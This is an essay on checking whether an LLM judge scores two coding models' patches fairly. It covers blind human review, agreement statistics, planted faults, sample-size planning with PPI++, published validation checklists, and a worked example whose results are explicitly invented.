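*Blind* means that the engineers don't know which model wrote a patch, what claims its note contains or what verdict the judge gave. They should check the verdict that enters the score, not the steps leading up to it. If a judge reaches its verdict in five steps, each right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the verdict wrong, only about 77% of its verdicts will be right. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validated its final labels for this reason, using four human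 raters and two AI models.

Two engineers should also test some of the same patches independently, to check how reliable their own judgments are. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compared its judge with human labels on 152 items, 30 of which had two human raters. The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.395, and with the judge at 0.405 to 0.469. The paper infers that most of the disagreement comes from ambiguous cases rather than from the judge. That may be right, but with only 30 items, an agreement rate of 75% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

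A test that edits outputs needs unedited copies as a control. The *Judge Reliability Harness*, a free tool from RAND, rewrites outputs in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict and counts how often the judge responds correctly. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, four judges gave the expected grade to an average of 35% to 53% of reformatted essays, depending on the kind of reformatting, and to only 37.5% of exact duplicates. Most of the failures on reformatted essays would therefore probably have happened without any reformatting, although the paper attributes them to sensitivity to layout. The company should therefore resubmit some patches unchanged and compare the results with those for the edited patches.

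The run of A against itself has a similar purpose, since there is no difference for the judge to find. But passing such a test isn't enough. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a study in which a judge passed every test of this kind but missed both strict thresholds for usefulness on the actual target. The script should also record every judge reply it couldn't read and what it did next, which Yang and colleagues count as part of a judge's reliability.

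The projects' own tests are a better second evaluator for the company than another AI model, or several. The tests have faults, but the notes don't affect their results. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models look for invalid labels. Of those labels, 26% were missed by every model and only 2% were caught by every model. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), AI validators looked for faulty sentence pairs in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. They found 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while one person found 47%. The validators still agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did, but a validator that approved every pair would have agreed on about 94.5%, because only 5.5% were faulty.

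### How many patches to test

Suppose the judge's specificity is about 0.8 and the engineers find 200 failed patches from each model. The standard error of each estimated specificity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{200}}=0.028,$$

or 2.8 points. If half of a model's patches fail, an error of 2.8 points in specificity moves its expected score by 1.4 points. Two independent errors of that size put a standard error of about 2 points on the difference between the models' scores. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 4 points either way, so the 3.5-point gain is not secure. B's specificity would only have to be 7 points lower than A's to produce the whole gain. Sensitivity is uncertain too. At 0.9, with 200 working patches from each model, it raises the combined standard error to 2.5 points.

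Samples of this size can still reveal a large difference. On Fiedler's engineering questions, the judge Mistral Large had a specificity of 79.6% on Qwen's answers, also with a standard error of about 2.8 points. On Gemma 3's answers it was 63.7%. The interval for the gap ran from 7 to 25 points, so a company with a judge like that would know it had a problem. The estimate can be much less precise when wrong answers are scarce. In biology, where Gemma 3 was right on about three quarters of the questions, the interval for the judge's specificity on its answers ran from 21% to 49%.

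To find about 200 failed and 200 working patches from each model, the engineers have to test 400 per model. They could then ignore the judge and simply compare how many patches work, with a standard error of 3.5 points on the true gain. It is better to combine both kinds of evidence. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a way to plan this. Let $n^*$ be the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge, $N$ the number of outputs the judge rates, and $R^2$ the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's. Rearranging Kim's formula, the number of human reviews needed is

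$$n=\frac{1-R^2}{1/n^*-R^2/N}.$$

If AI ratings predict human reviews with an $R^2$ of 0.7, 65 human reviews plus 2,000 AI ratings give an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews alone. The company's judge has an $R^2$ of only about 0.5, so 400 tested patches plus 10,000 verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 770 tested patches alone. Even with unlimited verdicts, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 800 tested patches.

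The table assumes a true gain of 5 points, which is what a measured gain of 3.5 points implies if the judge treats both models alike. It also assumes that the company combines the two kinds of evidence with PPI++, the correction that gives a weak judge less weight.

| Patches tested per model | Standard error of the true gain | Chance that the 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 points | 50% |
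| 850 | 1.8 points | 80% |
| 1,250 | 1.5 points | 92% |

So with 400 patches per model, the company would miss a real 5-point improvement half the time. These figures are for independent samples. Testing both models' patches for the same reports usually reduces the standard error, because some bugs are hard for both. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, using the same 400 reports for both models would reduce the tests' part of the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.5.

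The company could also concentrate its human reviews where the judge is weakest, for example on an unfamiliar programming language. In one of Kim's examples, the judge has an $R^2$ of 0.8 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half. The most efficient plan needs 33 human reviews of the first half and 61 of the second, 94 in all. Spreading them evenly would take about 101, so the saving is small. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%.

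A narrower claim can save much more. Before releasing B, the company may only need to know that it isn't more than 3 points worse than A. If B is really 5 points better, 400 patches per model would be enough to establish this 88% of the time. Or the company could limit the claim to projects whose own tests reproduce the fault, where a program can test all the patches for almost nothing. The company would then learn little about projects without such tests.

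### What published procedures test and omit

Norman and colleagues end their audit of 21 judges with a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. It has five steps:

1. Report kappa or a similar statistic as the main measure of agreement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure the preference for one position.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off so that the system can't simply return a stored verdict.
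4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If agreement between repeats exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This procedure takes little effort and would expose many bad judges. But it uses public benchmarks, so a judge can pass every step and still treat A's and B's patches differently. The second step also doesn't apply to a judge that reads one patch at a time.

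The *Judge Reliability Harness* adds the edits that the protocol lacks, and the company could run it on its own models' patches. The published experiments are too small to support firm conclusions, with ten samples for each of three benchmarks and 16 for the fourth. A judge that gets nine of ten verdicts right could have a true accuracy of about 55% to over 99%. On the fourth benchmark, which uses records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of 16 planted violations and GPT‑4o missed two, a difference that could easily be chance. The edits also need checking, because people had to correct 14 of the 16 records in which a model was supposed to plant a violation. And because GPT‑4o mini wrote the original responses, the experiments couldn't test whether the judges favoured one model over another.

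Bean and colleagues turned their eight recommendations into a checklist of 27 items for benchmark developers.

| Recommendation | Items |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Give a precise working definition. State its scope and what it leaves out. Measure any components separately. |
| Measure only that | Control for unrelated tasks. Test the effect of format requirements. Validate any automatic reading of answers. |
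| Use representative tasks | Sample from the whole range. Verify every task's quality. Include tasks that test known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to wording. |
| Acknowledge reused data | State what the benchmark reuses. Analyse its strengths and limits. Compare results with the original. Explain the changes. |
| Prepare for leaks | Build in tests for leaked tasks. Keep some tasks secret. Investigate whether training data contained the source material. |
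| Use statistics | Justify the sample size. Give uncertainty for the main scores. Describe human raters and limit bias in recruiting and instructing them. Use metrics that preserve disagreement. |
| Analyse errors | Study common failures. Check whether they come from something other than the phenomenon. Discuss any scoring bias they reveal. |
| Justify validity | Relate the benchmark to real applications. Explain the choice of tasks and metrics. Compare it with similar benchmarks. Discuss its limits. |

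Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, and suggest publishing it with a reason for each omission. The checklist is the only one of the three procedures that covers leaked tasks and the link between the score and the claim, but it has less on AI judges. Its item on scoring bias comes closest to checking whether the evaluator's errors differ between two models, but a developer could complete it without measuring the evaluator's sensitivity or specificity on either model.

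Fiedler's seven-item reporting list fills that gap, since it includes the judge's error rates on each model. Fiedler also asks researchers to explain which sources of randomness their confidence intervals include. If the error rates look bad, Fiedler wants researchers to weaken the claim rather than pick the correction that gives the most favourable result. The company needs something from each of the four lists.

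### Cost and new versions

If testing a patch takes half an hour, 800 patches take 400 hours and 2,500 take 1,250 hours. By the time the engineers finish, the company may have a version C, and the judge might treat its patches differently again. Fiedler acknowledges that labelling each new model's outputs can be a substantial continuing burden. A small team that followed every procedure above for every version would have little time for other work.

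But the amount of checking should depend on the decision. Suppose the company is already 80% sure that B is better and will release it unless a check counts against it. If a mistaken release would take 1,000 hours to repair, even a perfect check would save only 200 hours on average, so 400 hours of testing isn't worth it. If the repairs would take 20,000 hours, a perfect check would save 4,000 on average. The judge and a few dozen planted faults are probably enough for choosing between two experimental versions that nobody outside the company will use, but applying B's patches unattended to hospital software would need far more checking.

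It makes sense to start by running A against itself, removing the notes and rescoring the patches, because these checks take hardly any of the engineers' time. If the gain disappears at that stage, there is no reason to test 800 patches.

Much of the work can also be reused when the model or the judge changes. To compare C with B, the engineers only have to test C's patches, as long as the old reports still resemble current ones and C didn't train on them. If the company replaces the judge, it can run the new one on all the patches the engineers have already tested. It should also rerun the current judge on those patches regularly, because Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. If a judge that used to repeat 97 of 100 stored verdicts now repeats only 85, its old error rates may no longer hold.

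### The verdict

The company decides on 400 patches per model, chosen at random and separately for A and B. It runs the cheap checks first, with these invented results:

| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of A | 0.3-point difference | The script doesn't create a gain of this size |
| All patches without their notes | Gain falls from 3.5 to 2.9 points | The notes explain little of it |
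| 100 working patches per model with the code broken | Judge rejects 81 of A's and 78 of B's | No sign of a large difference, but one of 10 points is possible |
| 4,000 newer reports | 3.0-point gain (interval 0.8 to 5.2) | Leaked fixes don't explain all of it |
| Projects' own tests on 3,000 reports | 1.8-point gain (interval −0.7 to 4.3) | Weak support |

The engineers then test the patches. Of A's 400 patches, 200 work, and the judge had accepted 180 of those and 40 of the 200 failures. Of B's 400, 216 work, and the judge had accepted 194 of those and 42 of the 184 failures. The judge's sensitivity is about 90% for both models. Its specificity is 80% for A and 77% for B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it accounts for a little over one point of the measured gain.

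Combining the engineers' results with the judge's 20,000 verdicts gives an estimated true gain of 3.7 points, with a standard error of 2.6 and a 95% interval from −1.4 to 8.8. If the company had no earlier opinion about the gain, it should now be about 92% sure that B is better. If it knows from experience that about two thirds of new versions fall within 3 points of the old one, it should be about 86% sure. The projects' tests raise both figures a little, though nobody has measured whether those tests favour B.

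The evidence supports a verdict like this:

> For bug reports like those customers filed during the test, a single patch from B is probably more likely to work than one from A. The best estimate is about 4 more working patches per 100 reports, but the data are compatible with anything from 1 fewer to 9 more. The test did not cover software design, security holes that appear only later, or projects unlike the customers'.

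That is enough to release B to some customers and keep A available, since the company can reverse the decision. It isn't enough to advertise a 5-point improvement or to call B a better programmer. For a firmer claim, the engineers could test another 850 patches per model, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points. The company should fix the number of patches in advance. If it keeps testing and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, it will find "improvements" between equal models far more often than 5% of the time.
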